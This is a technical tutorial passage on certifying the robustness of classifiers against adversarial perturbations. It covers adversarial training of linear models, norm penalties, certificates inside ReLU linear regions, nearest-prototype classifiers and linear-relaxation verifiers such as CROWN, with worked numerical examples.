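The l_1 norm comes from the perturbations and the l_2 norm from gradient descent, so the result generally differs from the support vector machine for l_∞ distances. With the inputs (3, 1) and (−3, −1), the worst-case margin for non-negative weights is (3 − ε)w_1 + (1 − ε)w_2. Ordinary training (ε = 0) gives the direction (3, 1) and an l_∞ radius of 10/4 = 2.5. Training at ε = 0.5 gives (5, 1) and a radius of 16/6 ≈ 2.67. For 1 ≤ ε < 3, the second weight is zero and the radius reaches its maximum of 3. In this example, training at a small ε gives a radius well above ε but below the maximum.

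An earlier proof of this convergence, from 2020, required step sizes exponentially small in the number of features. Feng and Paudice allow any constant step size and show that the distance to the limiting direction shrinks like ln ln t/ln t after t steps. No analysis can improve this rate in general, and it is very slow, with the ratio still at 0.19 after a million steps.

The loss behaves worse than in ordinary training. For any ε and any number of steps, the loss on some dataset stays above a constant that depends only on ε, even though the loss on each fixed separable dataset tends to zero. On such datasets the loss can also increase infinitely often, whereas in ordinary logistic regression large steps cause an unstable early phase, after which the loss decreases steadily.

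### A norm penalty as protection against a shared budget

The penalty λ||w||_q also has an exact interpretation as protection against perturbations, but with a different limit on them. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, consider an adversary who may perturb all m training inputs, subject to a limit on the total:

||δ_1||_p + … + ||δ_m||_p ≤ c

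Their theorem states that if no hyperplane classifies every training example correctly, then minimising the worst-case total hinge loss under this budget is the same problem as minimising

c||w||_q + Σ max(0, 1 − y_i s_i)

This is a support vector machine with a norm penalty. Dimitris Bertsimas and Apostolos Fertis found the linear case independently in 2008.

The proof shows that the two expressions are equal for every w and b. First, perturbing input i by δ_i lowers y_i s_i by at most ||w||_q ||δ_i||_p, so it raises that example's hinge loss by at most the same amount. The total hinge loss over all examples therefore rises by at most c||w||_q.

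Second, the adversary can achieve an increase of c||w||_q. Since the data are not separable, for any w and b some example t has y_t s_t ≤ 0. Its hinge loss is therefore at least 1, on the sloping part of the loss. If the adversary uses the whole budget to perturb this example in the worst direction, its loss rises by exactly c||w||_q, which completes the proof.

If the data are separable, the first half still holds, so the penalised loss is an upper bound on the worst case. The second half can fail, because every example may be far enough from the decision boundary that part of the perturbation causes no loss.

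Adversarial training gives each example a separate budget ε, and its total hinge loss is Σ max(0, 1 − y_i s_i + ε||w||_q). Suppose the running example's weights, with ||w||_1 = 7, give four training examples y_i s_i values of 3, 2, 1.5 and −0.5.

| l_∞ budget | Total hinge loss |
|---|---|
| none | 1.5 |
| 0.1 for each example | 2.4 |
| 0.4 shared by all four | 4.3 |
| 0.4 for each example | 9.2 |

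The second and third rows allow the same total perturbation. When each example has its own budget, most of the perturbation goes to examples with enough margin to withstand it. If the examples share one budget, the adversary can apply all of it to the misclassified example, where every unit has its full effect, so the penalty never diminishes.

Giving each of the m examples a separate budget of c allows a total disturbance of mc. Xu and colleagues consider this overly conservative when the disturbances are noise that is unlikely to affect every example at once. But separate budgets are the relevant ones for a certified radius, because an attacker at test time can perturb each input by up to ε regardless of the others. A support vector machine's penalty therefore doesn't guarantee any particular radius.

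The theorem also suggests how to choose the penalty coefficient. If the size of the disturbances is roughly known, one can simulate their total and set the coefficient to a value c that the total rarely exceeds. The penalised loss then bounds the loss on the disturbed data with high probability. Rescaling the features before training amounts to assuming that some features are noisier than others.

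Later work describes both budgets as limits on how far the data distribution can move. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one distribution must move to form another. Limiting the average movement corresponds to a shared budget, and limiting the largest movement to separate budgets. Under the average limit, the worst-case loss is at most the ordinary loss plus the limit times the loss's Lipschitz constant, which is the most the loss can change per unit of input change. Earlier researchers had shown that this bound is tight for linear models. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) builds on a related result for binary classifiers, linear or not, that adversarial training is equivalent to training with a penalty on a generalised length of the decision boundary.

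### Regression

In linear regression, the model predicts a number y by w·x, with error e = y − w·x. As before, perturbations can raise the absolute error to at most |e| + ε||w||_q, so the worst-case squared error is

(|e| + ε||w||_q)² = e² + 2ε|e| ||w||_q + ε²||w||_q²

The lasso, a standard method for finding sparse weights, minimises the average of e² plus a penalty, λ||w||_1. Ridge regression uses the penalty λ||w||_2² instead. Ribeiro and colleagues compared adversarial training with both methods and found that, on data from 442 diabetes patients, l_∞ adversarial training gave weights almost indistinguishable from the lasso's as the strength of each method varied.

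A short calculation shows when the match is exact. Suppose that all outputs are positive, each feature averages zero over the data, and the weights are small enough that no error is negative. The average error then equals the average output ȳ, whatever w is, and the average worst-case squared error is

(average of e²) + 2εȳ||w||_q + ε²||w||_q²

The added terms depend on w only through ||w||_q and grow with it. Each ε therefore has a matching λ for which the lasso (q = 1) or ridge regression (q = 2) has the same solution.

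Adversarial training differs from ridge regression and the lasso when there are more features than examples and many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. Ridge regression and the lasso approach a perfect fit only as λ tends to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training gives the perfect fit with the smallest ||w||_q for every ε up to a threshold computable from the data. With a single example, where y = 1 and x has l_2 norm 1, the best w is ax for some a between 0 and 1. The worst-case error is 1 − a + εa, so adversarial training gives a = 1 when ε is below 1 and a = 0 when ε is above 1. Ridge regression gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which decreases smoothly as λ grows.

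In simulations with independent Gaussian features, this threshold grew with the number of features, so perfect fits became more robust. This holds only if the fit minimises the dual of the norm that limits the perturbations. When the fit minimises ||w||_2 but the perturbations have limited l_∞ norm, the upper bound on the extra error grows like √d.

The ε in adversarial training is also easier to choose than the lasso's λ. The lasso's standard error guarantee requires λ to be proportional to the noise level, which is usually unknown. The middle term of the worst-case squared error contains |e|, so the penalty grows with the noise. For m examples with bounded features and Gaussian noise, Ribeiro and colleagues prove that an ε of order √((log d)/m) gives a guarantee of the same order as the lasso's, without using the noise level. In a test on wheat genetics, adversarial training with ε chosen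 this way performed about as well as a lasso tuned by cross-validation.

The square-root lasso, which minimises the sum of the root mean squared error and λ||w||_1, has the same advantage and also protects against perturbations. In a table with one example per row, adversarial training limits the change to each row, while the square-root lasso limits the change to each column.

Recent work applies this closed form to kernel methods, as well as to the sparse principal component analysis of Vävinggren and colleagues. Kernel methods fit a linear model to a possibly infinite list of transformed features. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) perturbs these features, which gives an upper bound on the worst error under matching perturbations of the original input. The method minimises this bound by solving a series of weighted ridge regressions.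 With its default radius, it often did about as well as kernel ridge regression tuned by cross-validation.

If the data are Gaussian and e has mean zero and standard deviation τ, the average of |e| is τ√(2/π), so the expected worst-case squared error under l_2 perturbations is τ² + 2√(2/π) ετ||w||_2 + ε²||w||_2². *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) uses an equivalent expression to track the error throughout training by stochastic gradient descent.

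### Robustness on new inputs

A classifier may have large radii on its training data and small ones on new inputs. In *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) bound the difference for linear classifiers without a bias. Their bound applies to all weight vectors with ||w||_a ≤ W, where the exponent a need not be q. It uses the Rademacher complexity R, which measures how well such classifiers can match random labels on the training inputs.

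For l_p perturbations of size ε, let the adversarial error be the probability that some allowed perturbation makes the classifier wrong on a new input. With probability at least 1 − η over the choice of m training examples, the adversarial error is at most

L + (2/ρ) [R + (εW/(2√m)) max(d^(1/q − 1/a), 1)] + 3√(ln(2/η)/(2m))

Here L is the average training loss. The loss on an example is 1 if its worst-case value ys − ε||w||_q is zero or less, 0 if that value is at least ρ, and decreases linearly in between. A classifier that gets its perturbed training examples right by a margin of at least ρ will probably also get perturbed new examples right, if its weights are small and there are many training examples.

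Robustness adds the term with ε inside the brackets. Its last factor is the largest possible ||w||_q among vectors with ||w||_a = 1. If a ≤ q, this factor is 1 regardless of the number of features d. For l_∞ perturbations, q = 1, so the factor is 1 when training limits ||w||_1 and √d when it limits ||w||_2. For 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, √d is 28. Awasthi and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the complexity with the same factor, so a better proof could not remove it. They recommend penalising a norm ||w||_a with a ≤ q, which includes the dual norm ||w||_q.

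An l_1 limit on the weights helps when a classifier with sparse weights fits the data well, but it doesn't help for every classifier. To include a vector of 784 equal weights, for example, an l_1 limit has to be 28 times as large as an l_2 limit.

For networks with one hidden layer, their general bound also grows with the square root of the number of hidden units. Chu bounds the gap between the ordinary and adversarial complexities without dependence on width or depth. However, this bound shrinks more slowly with more data, at order m^(−1/d) instead of 1/√m, and hardly shrinks at all when d = 784.

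## Certifying a ReLU network inside one linear region

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and on each region the score is affine, meaning a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Within the region containing x, the network therefore behaves exactly like a linear classifier, and the distance formula |s|/||w||_q gives a certificate there. The formula doesn't apply to the network as a whole, because the overall score is a nonlinear function of the input.

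### Why the network is affine on each region

A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and a bias to get a number z, called its pre-activation, and outputs max(0, z). The unit is on when z is positive, so that it outputs z, and off otherwise, when it outputs 0. As long as no unit switches between on and off, each layer is an affine function of the previous layer, so the whole network is a composition of affine functions and is therefore an affine function of its input.

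A linear region is a set of inputs on which the same units are on. As a running example, take a network with two features and two hidden units:

h_1 = max(0, x_1 + x_2 − 1)

h_2 = max(0, x_1 − x_2)

f = h_1 − 2h_2 + 1

The sign of f gives the predicted class. The units switch between active and inactive on the lines x_1 + x_2 = 1 and x_1 = x_2, which divide the plane into four linear regions.

| Units on | f on this region |
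|---|---|
| both | −x_1 + 3x_2 |
| only h_1 | x_1 + x_2 |
| only h_2 | −2x_1 + 2x_2 + 1 |
| neither | 1 |

Deep networks have too many linear regions to list. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that Montúfar and colleagues showed the number grows exponentially with depth. A single-region certificate needs only the region that contains x, and a forward pass, the ordinary calculation of the network's output, is enough to describe that region.

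Let W^(l) and b^(l) be the weights and biases of layer l, and let Σ^(l) be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer l that is on at x and a 0 for each unit that is off. Start with V^(1) = W^(1) and a^(1) = b^(1), and then compute for each further layer

V^(l+1) = W^(l+1) Σ^(l) V^(l)

a^(l+1) = W^(l+1) Σ^(l) a^(l) + b^(l+1)

Row j of V^(l) and entry j of a^(l) give the pre-activation of unit j in layer l as an affine function of the original input. The last layer gives the local weights and bias of the score. Each hidden unit would switch on or off at the hyperplane V_j·z + a_j = 0. The region consists of the inputs z that lie on the same side of every hyperplane as x, so it is a convex polytope with at most one face per hidden unit.

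Singla and Feizi (2019) give an algorithm for this calculation in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*. They avoid standard automatic differentiation because it would need a separate gradient computation for every hidden unit.

### Two distances

Croce and colleagues apply the distance formula twice. The distance d_D from x to the local decision boundary is |s|/||w||_q, where w contains the local weights of the score. With several classes, d_D is the smallest such distance over the rival classes, as for a linear classifier. The distance d_B from x to the edge of the region is

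d_B = min over hidden units j of |V_j·x + a_j| / ||V_j||_q

A unit with V_j = 0 can't switch inside the region, so the minimum leaves it out.

The smaller of d_D and d_B is always a sound certified radius, and it is exact if d_D ≤ d_B. To prove this, first take a perturbation δ with norm less than d_B and move from x to x + δ in a straight line. The local formulas hold until some unit switches. For unit j to be the first to switch, its pre-activation would have to change by |V_j·x + a_j|, but Hölder's inequality limits the change to ||V_j||_q ||δ||_p, which is smaller. So no unit switches, and x + δ is still in the region.

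If d_B < d_D, the network equals its local affine function throughout the ball of radius d_B. That function has no zero closer than d_D, so the decision stays the same within that ball and d_B is sound.

If d_D ≤ d_B, the same reasoning shows that no perturbation smaller than d_D changes the decision. The smallest perturbation that brings the affine function to zero has norm d_D, so it ends inside the region or on its edge. The network equals the affine function there because ReLU networks are continuous. The network's score is therefore zero at that point, and d_D is the exact distance to its decision boundary.

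Singla and Feizi derived the same bound for the l_2 norm and called it the simplex certificate. Computing it took about 0.004 seconds for a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, compared with the 0.7 to 1.3 seconds earlier papers reported for other certificates.

### The two distances in the running network

At x = (2, 1), both units are on and f = 1. The local weights are (−1, 3), with l_1 norm 4, so the l_∞ distance to the local decision boundary is d_D = 1/4 = 0.25. The pre-activations are 2 and 1, and each unit's weights have l_1 norm 2, so the lines where the units switch off are at l_∞ distances 1 and 0.5, and d_B = 0.5. Since d_D < d_B, the exact l_∞ distance from x to the network's decision boundary is 0.25. The minimal perturbation (0.25, −0.25) moves x to (2.25, 0.75), where f = 0.

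At x = (1.5, 1.4), both units are on again and f = 2.7, so d_D = 2.7/4 = 0.675. But h_2 has a pre-activation of only 0.1, so its line is 0.05 away. The certificate is therefore d_B = 0.05, even though the true distance is 0.675.

The true distance is 0.675. The perturbation (0.675, −0.675) leads to (2.175, 0.725), where f = 1.9 − 2.9 + 1 = 0, and no smaller perturbation reaches the decision boundary in any region. Where both units are on, the boundary lies on the line −x_1 + 3x_2 = 0, which is 0.675 away. Where h_2 is off, f is at least 1, so there is no boundary. Where only h_2 is on, x_1 + x_2 is at most 1, and every such point is at least 0.95 away.

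The true distance equals d_D here only because the local boundary's nearest point happens to lie in the same region as x. In general, when d_D exceeds d_B, d_D can be larger or smaller than the true distance.

| Input | f | d_D | d_B | Certified radius | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (1.5, 1.4) | 2.7 | 0.675 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.675 |
| (1, 1.2) | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
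| (0, 3) | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.25 |

At (1, 1.2), only h_1 is on and the local function is x_1 + x_2. The distance d_D = 1.1 is not a valid certified radius, because h_2 switches on a short distance away and makes the score fall faster than the local function does.

The certificate can also be needlessly small because switching a unit on or off doesn't always change the function's linear formula. If h_2 had no influence on f, crossing the line x_1 = x_2 wouldn't change the formula for f, but the line would still limit d_B.

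### Searching the neighbouring regions

When d_B is the smaller distance, we can cross the nearest face and examine the region on the other side. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) turns this into an exact search called GeoCert. It keeps a list of faces sorted by distance from x and repeatedly takes the nearest. If that face is part of the decision boundary, its distance is the exact size of the smallest perturbation that flips the classification. Otherwise the search crosses the face and adds the new region's faces to the list. Crossing a face usually switches only one unit, so the new region is easy to describe.

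At (1.5, 1.4), the search crosses the line x_1 = x_2 at distance 0.05, finds no decision boundary in the next region and stops at 0.675. At every stage, the distance to the nearest face on the list is a sound radius, so stopping early still gives a certificate.

The number of regions to search can grow exponentially. Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on networks with 40 and 70 hidden units that told handwritten 1s from 7s. GeoCert took an average of 4.0 and 1.3 seconds per image, respectively, to compute exact l_∞ distances. Mixed-integer programming, a general optimisation method that treats each unit's on/off state as a binary variable, took 0.7 and 0.9 seconds. On a network with 60 hidden units, neither method finished in five minutes, but GeoCert had proved the larger radius for every image they examined. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (2020) also uses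 projections onto boundaries, and reports l_2 certification several orders of magnitude faster than existing exact tools.

Croce and colleagues examined at most five neighbouring regions. On networks with 1,024 hidden units, this raised the average l_2 certificate from 0.22 to 0.29 for MNIST digits and from 0.30 to 0.41 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images. Linear relaxations, which cover many regions at once, gave 0.69 and 0.50 for the same networks.

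### Training for larger regions

In an ordinary network, d_B is tiny for most inputs. It is a minimum over all hidden units, often a thousand or more, while d_D is a minimum over a few rival classes. Croce and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training loss that pushes both kinds of hyperplane away from each training input:

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D)

Here d_D is negative if the network misclassifies the input. γ_B and γ_D are target distances, and each term is zero when its distance exceeds its target. With both targets at 0.3, the example network's penalty at (2, 1) is 0.17, all from the decision boundary term. At (1.5, 1.4) it is 0.83, all from the term for the edge of the region.

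The penalty averages over several of the nearest hyperplanes because moving only the nearest one would be slow. For the region's edges, the average covers the nearest 10% of the hidden units at the start of training, and this share gradually falls to 2%.

The table gives the share of test images for which d_D ≤ d_B in the l_2 norm, which means the exact distance is known. The results are from 2018 and cover small networks.

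| Dataset | One hidden layer, ordinary training | One hidden layer, with penalty | Ten hidden layers, with penalty | Convolutional, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 1.12% | 99.97% | 94.86% | 0.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.37% | 11.22% | 9.90% | 0.09% |
| MNIST | 0.02% | 0.20% | 0.06% | 0.00% |

The paper's text gives exact answers for 12,596 of 12,630 traffic signs, or 99.73%, so the 99.97% may be a misprint. With one hidden layer, the penalty lowered the test error on traffic signs from 12.27% to 11.15% but raised it on Fashion-MNIST from 9.61% to 10.22%.

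A high share of exact answers doesn't mean a network is especially robust. The traffic-sign network's average distance to the decision boundary was about 0.69, close enough for the boundary to lie inside most images' regions. Attacks on the MNIST network needed perturbations of 1.69 on average, while the edge of an image's region was typically much closer.

The penalty mainly helps by making networks easier for other methods to certify, because fewer units can switch near each input. On 1,000 MNIST digits with l_∞ perturbations up to 0.1, a mixed-integer solver ran for almost 2,000 minutes on an ordinary convolutional network and certified almost nothing. With the penalty, it took 35 to 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3% of the cases. Adversarial training alone produced a network that attacks fooled on only 3.0% of digits, but the solver and a linear relaxation together couldn't certify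 any of its decisions. After training with both the penalty and adversarial examples, attacks succeeded on 3.6% of digits and the certificates covered the rest.

Penalising only d_D doesn't have the same effect. For the MNIST network with one hidden layer, leaving out the d_B term reduced the average certified l_2 radius from 0.69 to 0.35, while the perturbation that attacks needed stayed at 1.69. On Fashion-MNIST, attacks needed larger perturbations without the d_B term, 1.30 instead of 0.85. Larger regions can therefore make robustness easier to prove without increasing it.

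Regions can also grow around the training data without any penalty. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) reports that in ordinary training, long after the network fits the data, the region boundaries move away from the training inputs and towards the decision boundary. The network becomes resistant to attacks at about the same time. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) illustrates this movement in a network trained on MNIST.

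### One certificate for every p

A certificate in one norm may guarantee little in another. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) describe an MNIST network trained for provable l_∞ robustness. Its certified error was 4.4% at an l_∞ radius of 0.1, but the same certification methods couldn't certify any of its decisions at an l_1 radius of 1 or an l_2 radius of 0.3. They show that certificates in l_1 and l_∞ together give a useful certificate for every p in between.

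Suppose a linear classifier's decision is the same throughout an l_1 ball of radius r_1 and an l_∞ ball of radius r_∞, both centred at x. The inputs with that decision form a half-space, which is convex, so the decision is also constant on the convex hull of the two balls. The l_p certificate is the radius of the largest l_p ball that fits inside the hull.

The distance formula gives this radius. An l_1 distance of at least r_1 means that no weight exceeds |s|/r_1 in absolute value. An l_∞ distance of at least r_∞ means that the absolute weights add up to at most |s|/r_∞. The l_p distance |s|/||w||_q is smallest when ||w||_q is as large as these two limits allow. For q > 1, that happens when as many weights as possible are at the upper limit |s|/r_1, one more weight takes what remains of the sum, and the rest are zero. If k is the whole part of r_1/r_∞ and α its fractional part, the certified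 radius is

r_1 / (k + α^q)^(1/q)

The classifier with weights (4, −2, 1) and score 3 has r_1 = 3/4 and r_∞ = 3/7. Among weights with the same l_1 and l_∞ norms, (4, 3, 0) has the largest l_2 norm, 5, so the certified l_2 radius is 3/5 = 0.6, close to the true distance of 0.655. The largest l_2 ball inside the union of the l_1 and l_∞ balls, without the rest of their convex hull, has a radius of only 0.485.

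The difference is greater in high dimensions. For 784 pixels with r_1 = 1 and r_∞ = 0.1, the hull gives an l_2 radius of 0.316, while the union gives 0.105. The hull's radius doesn't depend on the number of features, and for p = 2 it is always at least √(r_1 r_∞).

This argument applies to each hyperplane that bounds the linear region and to each local decision boundary, but not to the whole network, because a ReLU network's decision region need not be convex. Let r_1 be the smaller of d_D and d_B in the l_1 norm, and r_∞ the smaller in the l_∞ norm. Then the l_p distance to each of these hyperplanes is at least the value the formula gives, so that value is a sound certified radius for the network.

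Croce and Hein trained convolutional networks with the region penalty in both l_1 and l_∞. They allowed any perturbation within an l_1, l_2 or l_∞ ball, with radii 1, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively for MNIST. They used linear relaxations and mixed-integer programming to prove that the error under these perturbations was at most 20.8% on MNIST and 64.6% on CIFAR-10. For ten networks trained in other ways, the proven upper bounds on error were at least 99.9% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. Compared with ordinary training, the region penalty raised test error on unaltered images from 0.85% to 3.04% on MNIST and from 23% to 47% on CIFAR-10.

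### Nearest-prototype classifiers

A nearest-prototype classifier stores a set of labelled points, called prototypes, and gives each input the class of the nearest one. If it measures distance in the l_2 norm, its decision boundary also consists of pieces of hyperplanes. An input z is equally far from prototypes u and v when ||z − u||_2² = ||z − v||_2². The squared terms in z cancel, which leaves a linear equation with weights proportional to v − u. If x is nearer to u, its l_p distance to this hyperplane is

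(||x − v||_2² − ||x − u||_2²) / (2||v − u||_q)

The classifier uses the l_2 norm, but the perturbation can be measured in any l_p norm. For u = (0, 0), v = (4, 2) and x = (0, 3), the squared distances from x to u and v are 9 and 17, so the numerator is 17 − 9 = 8. The distance from x to the boundary is 8/12 ≈ 0.667 in l_∞, 0.894 in l_2 and 1 in l_1.

A simpler certificate works for any norm that the classifier uses to measure distance. *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, 2020) uses half the difference between the distance from x to the nearest prototype of another class and the distance from x to the nearest prototype overall. Moving x by δ changes each distance by at most ||δ||, so the difference can't disappear until ||δ|| reaches half of it. The certificate takes almost no extra computation,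 because the classifier has already computed both distances. In the example it gives (√17 − 3)/2 ≈ 0.56 instead of 0.894. For the l_2 norm, the exact hyperplane distance is larger by a factor of (||x − u||_2 + ||x − v||_2)/||u − v||_2, which grows as x moves away from the line through the two prototypes.

When each class has several prototypes, the decision changes only if a prototype from another class, a rival, is nearer than every prototype of the original class. For each rival, the inputs where this happens form a convex polyhedron. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) first rule out most rivals using bounds from the hyperplane formula. They then solve one linear or quadratic program for each remaining rival, and the smallest answer is the exact minimal perturbation. This approach does not carry over to a ReLU network, because its decision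 region can involve exponentially many polyhedra.

On MNIST, computing exact l_2, l_1 and l_∞ distances for a classifier with 4,000 prototypes took 0.5 to 1.3 seconds per image. The classifier was 97.3% accurate on unaltered digits and 73.0% accurate under l_2 perturbations of size 1.58. The best of five neural networks with deterministic certificates had a certified accuracy of 62.8% at that radius. For an earlier classifier by Saralajew and colleagues, the half-difference certificate had proved an accuracy of only 34.4%, but exact calculation showed that the true figure was 67.1%.

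These exact methods depend on the l_2 norm. When a classifier compares prototypes in the l_1 or l_∞ norm, the boundaries are no longer hyperplanes, and Voráček and Hein prove that finding the minimal perturbation is NP-hard in most cases. Comparing raw pixels also works poorly on complex images, and the earlier classifier was only 48.6% accurate on CIFAR-10. Voráček and Hein reached 80.3% by comparing features from a fixed neural network instead, but the resulting certificates hold for bounded changes in those features, not in the pixels.

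## Certifying across many regions with linear relaxations

In the running network f = h_1 − 2h_2 + 1, the input (1.5, 1.4) gets an l_∞ certificate of only 0.05 from its own linear region, although the decision boundary is 0.675 away. A larger certificate has to hold in every linear region that the certified ball overlaps.

A linear relaxation covers all of these regions at once. For each unit that might switch inside the ball, it bounds the unit's output between two lines. It then combines the lines into one affine function that stays below the score everywhere in the ball. Hölder's inequality gives the minimum of this function over the ball, as before.

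### From unit ranges to a certificate

Let x be an input with a positive score, with a ball of radius ε around it. With several classes, the same steps apply to the difference between the predicted class's score and that of each other class.

A first-layer unit's pre-activation is an affine function of the input, z = v·x + a. By Hölder's inequality, its lowest value over the ball is l = z − ε||v||_q and its highest is u = z + ε||v||_q.

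If l ≥ 0, the unit is on throughout the ball and outputs z. If u ≤ 0, it is off throughout the ball and outputs 0. If l < 0 < u, it is undecided.

**Enclosing.** The graph of max(0, z) bends upwards at zero, so between l and u it never rises above the straight line joining its two endpoints. It also never falls below a line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1. For an undecided unit, then,

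αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, plus a constant. To bound it from below, we replace each undecided output by its lower line if its weight is positive and by its upper line if its weight is negative. The resulting bound is an affine function of that layer's pre-activations, which are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. We repeat the replacement layer by layer until we reach the input, which gives a vector a and a constant c such that the score is at least a·x′ + c for every x′ in the ball.

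**Finishing.** The lowest value of this affine function over the ball is

a·x + c − ε||a||_q

If the value is positive, no input in the ball changes the decision. This last step is Hölder's inequality again, as *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) and *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) point out. If the value is zero or negative, the calculation is inconclusive, because the affine function may lie well below the score.

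In deeper layers, the pre-activations are not affine in the input, so their ranges need separate bounds. Propagating intervals forward through the network takes the least computation, but it ignores that the units of a layer depend on the same input. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, recommend running the backward substitution for each unit's pre-activation, as if it were the score. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

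This version's final step uses a box instead of a ball. An l_∞ ball cut off at the allowed pixel range is still a box, so the final step handles that constraint exactly.

### The running network

At x = (1.5, 1.4) with an l_∞ radius of ε = 0.5, the pre-activations are 1.9 and 0.1, and both weight vectors have l_1 norm 2. The input to h_1 therefore stays between 0.9 and 2.9, so h_1 is always on. The input to h_2 lies in [−0.9, 1.1], so h_2 is undecided. Its weight in the score is −2, which calls for the upper line. The slope is 1.1/2 = 0.55 and the line is 0.55z + 0.495. Substituting gives

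f ≥ (x_1 + x_2 − 1) − 2(0.55(x_1 − x_2) + 0.495) + 1 = −0.1x_1 + 2.1x_2 − 0.99

At x this function equals 1.80, and its weights have l_1 norm 2.2. Its minimum over the ball is therefore 1.80 − 0.5 × 2.2 = 0.70. Because this is positive, 0.5 is a sound certified radius, ten times the single-region certificate.

The same calculation works for any ε from 0.05 to 0.95. The upper line then has slope 0.5 + 0.025/ε, the affine function equals 2.8 − 2ε at x, and its weights have l_1 norm 2 + 0.1/ε. The lower bound on the score is

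(2.8 − 2ε) − ε(2 + 0.1/ε) = 2.7 − 4ε

This bound reaches zero at ε = 0.675, which is the true distance. It is exact because the worst perturbation raises x_1 and lowers x_2, which takes the input of h_2 to the top of its range. The upper line meets the ReLU there, so the relaxation has no error at the worst perturbation.

The certified radius does not generally equal the true distance. At (1, 1.2) the bound for ε between 0.1 and 0.6 is 2.4 − 4ε, so the certified radius is 0.6, while the true distance is 0.65. The affine function is lowest where both features have fallen by ε. The input of h_2 is still −0.2 there, so the unit outputs zero, but the upper line has the value ε − 0.1.

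When more units are undecided, a single input rarely puts all of them at the ends of their ranges, and errors in one layer widen the ranges in the next. Marzari and colleagues work through an example network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each, over an l_∞ ball of radius 2.

| Method | Lower bound on the output | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| exact | −33 | 18.89 |
| linear relaxation | −42 | 24.3 |
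| intervals pushed forward | −56 | 32 |

Marzari and colleagues then narrow the ranges by running random inputs from the ball through the network and recording the smallest and largest pre-activation of each unit. This gave radii up to 3.62 times as large as those from worst-case methods, with a stated confidence of at least 99%. These radii are not certificates, because sampling can miss rare inputs.

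### From a dual program to α,β-CROWN

The lower lines 0 and z and the upper line form a triangle around the graph of an undecided unit. Minimising the score subject to one such triangle per unit is a linear program. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) uses such a relaxation to enclose every output that a perturbation in the ball can produce. If the predicted class is the same everywhere in the enclosing convex set, no perturbation in the ball can change it.

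They avoided solving the linear program by working with its dual, a second program in which every feasible solution gives a lower bound on the first program's optimal value. According to *Cascading Robustness Verification*, the dual's variables propagate the bound backwards through the layers. The amount of computation grew with the square of the number of hidden units, and a later version used random projections to make that growth linear.

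A system can also use the bound to detect attacks by flagging every input that it can't certify at radius ε. If an attacker moves an image by less than ε and changes its class, the original image lies in the ball around the altered one and has a different class, so the altered image can't have a certificate. Wong and Kolter therefore promise zero false negatives, though the system also flags some harmless inputs.

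A few months later, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) introduced Fast-Lin, which computes the bounds layer by layer without solving linear programs. Each layer takes about as much computation as the matrix products of a forward pass. Fast-Lin was at least 100 times faster than methods based on linear programming and gave bounds of similar quality.

CROWN, also from 2018, extended the approach beyond ReLU to any operation that lies between two affine functions on the relevant range. For example, on an interval where the graph of the sine bends downwards, the line between the endpoints lies below the graph and a tangent lies above it. The library auto_LiRPA applies such rules to arbitrary networks, including transformers, the architecture behind language models. The verifier α,β-CROWN builds on this library. The α stands for the slopes it optimises,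 and the β for the multipliers it uses when splitting a problem into cases.

### Choosing the slopes

The lower line αz is valid for every α between 0 and 1, but the choice of α can change the certificate considerably. At (0, 3), the running network has a score of 3 and the true l_∞ distance is 2.25. The pre-activations are 2 and −3, so h_1 becomes undecided when ε exceeds 1 and h_2 when ε exceeds 1.5. The weight of h_1 in the score is positive, so its lower line affects the certificate.

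| Lower line for h_1 | Certified radius at (0, 3) |
|---|---|
| slope 1 | 1.5 |
| slope 0 | 1.75 |
| best slope for each ε | about 1.84 |

When both units are undecided, the best slope is 1 − 1.5/ε, or about 0.19 at the final radius. This slope makes the weight of x_1 in the affine function zero.

No such formula is available for a large network, so α-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient ascent on the lower bound. It can stop at any time because every intermediate choice of slopes gives a valid bound. Akinwande and colleagues describe the results as competitive with those of linear programming, while the computation still runs efficiently on graphics processors. Better slopes don't remove the error of the upper line. In the two-layer example of Marzari and colleagues, only one lower line affects the lower bound, and its best slope raises the bound from −42 to about −40.7, which is still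 below the exact value of −33.

### Splitting into cases

A verifier can close the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately. At (0, 3), one split on h_2 is enough.

- If h_2 is off, f = h_1 + 1, which is at least 1.
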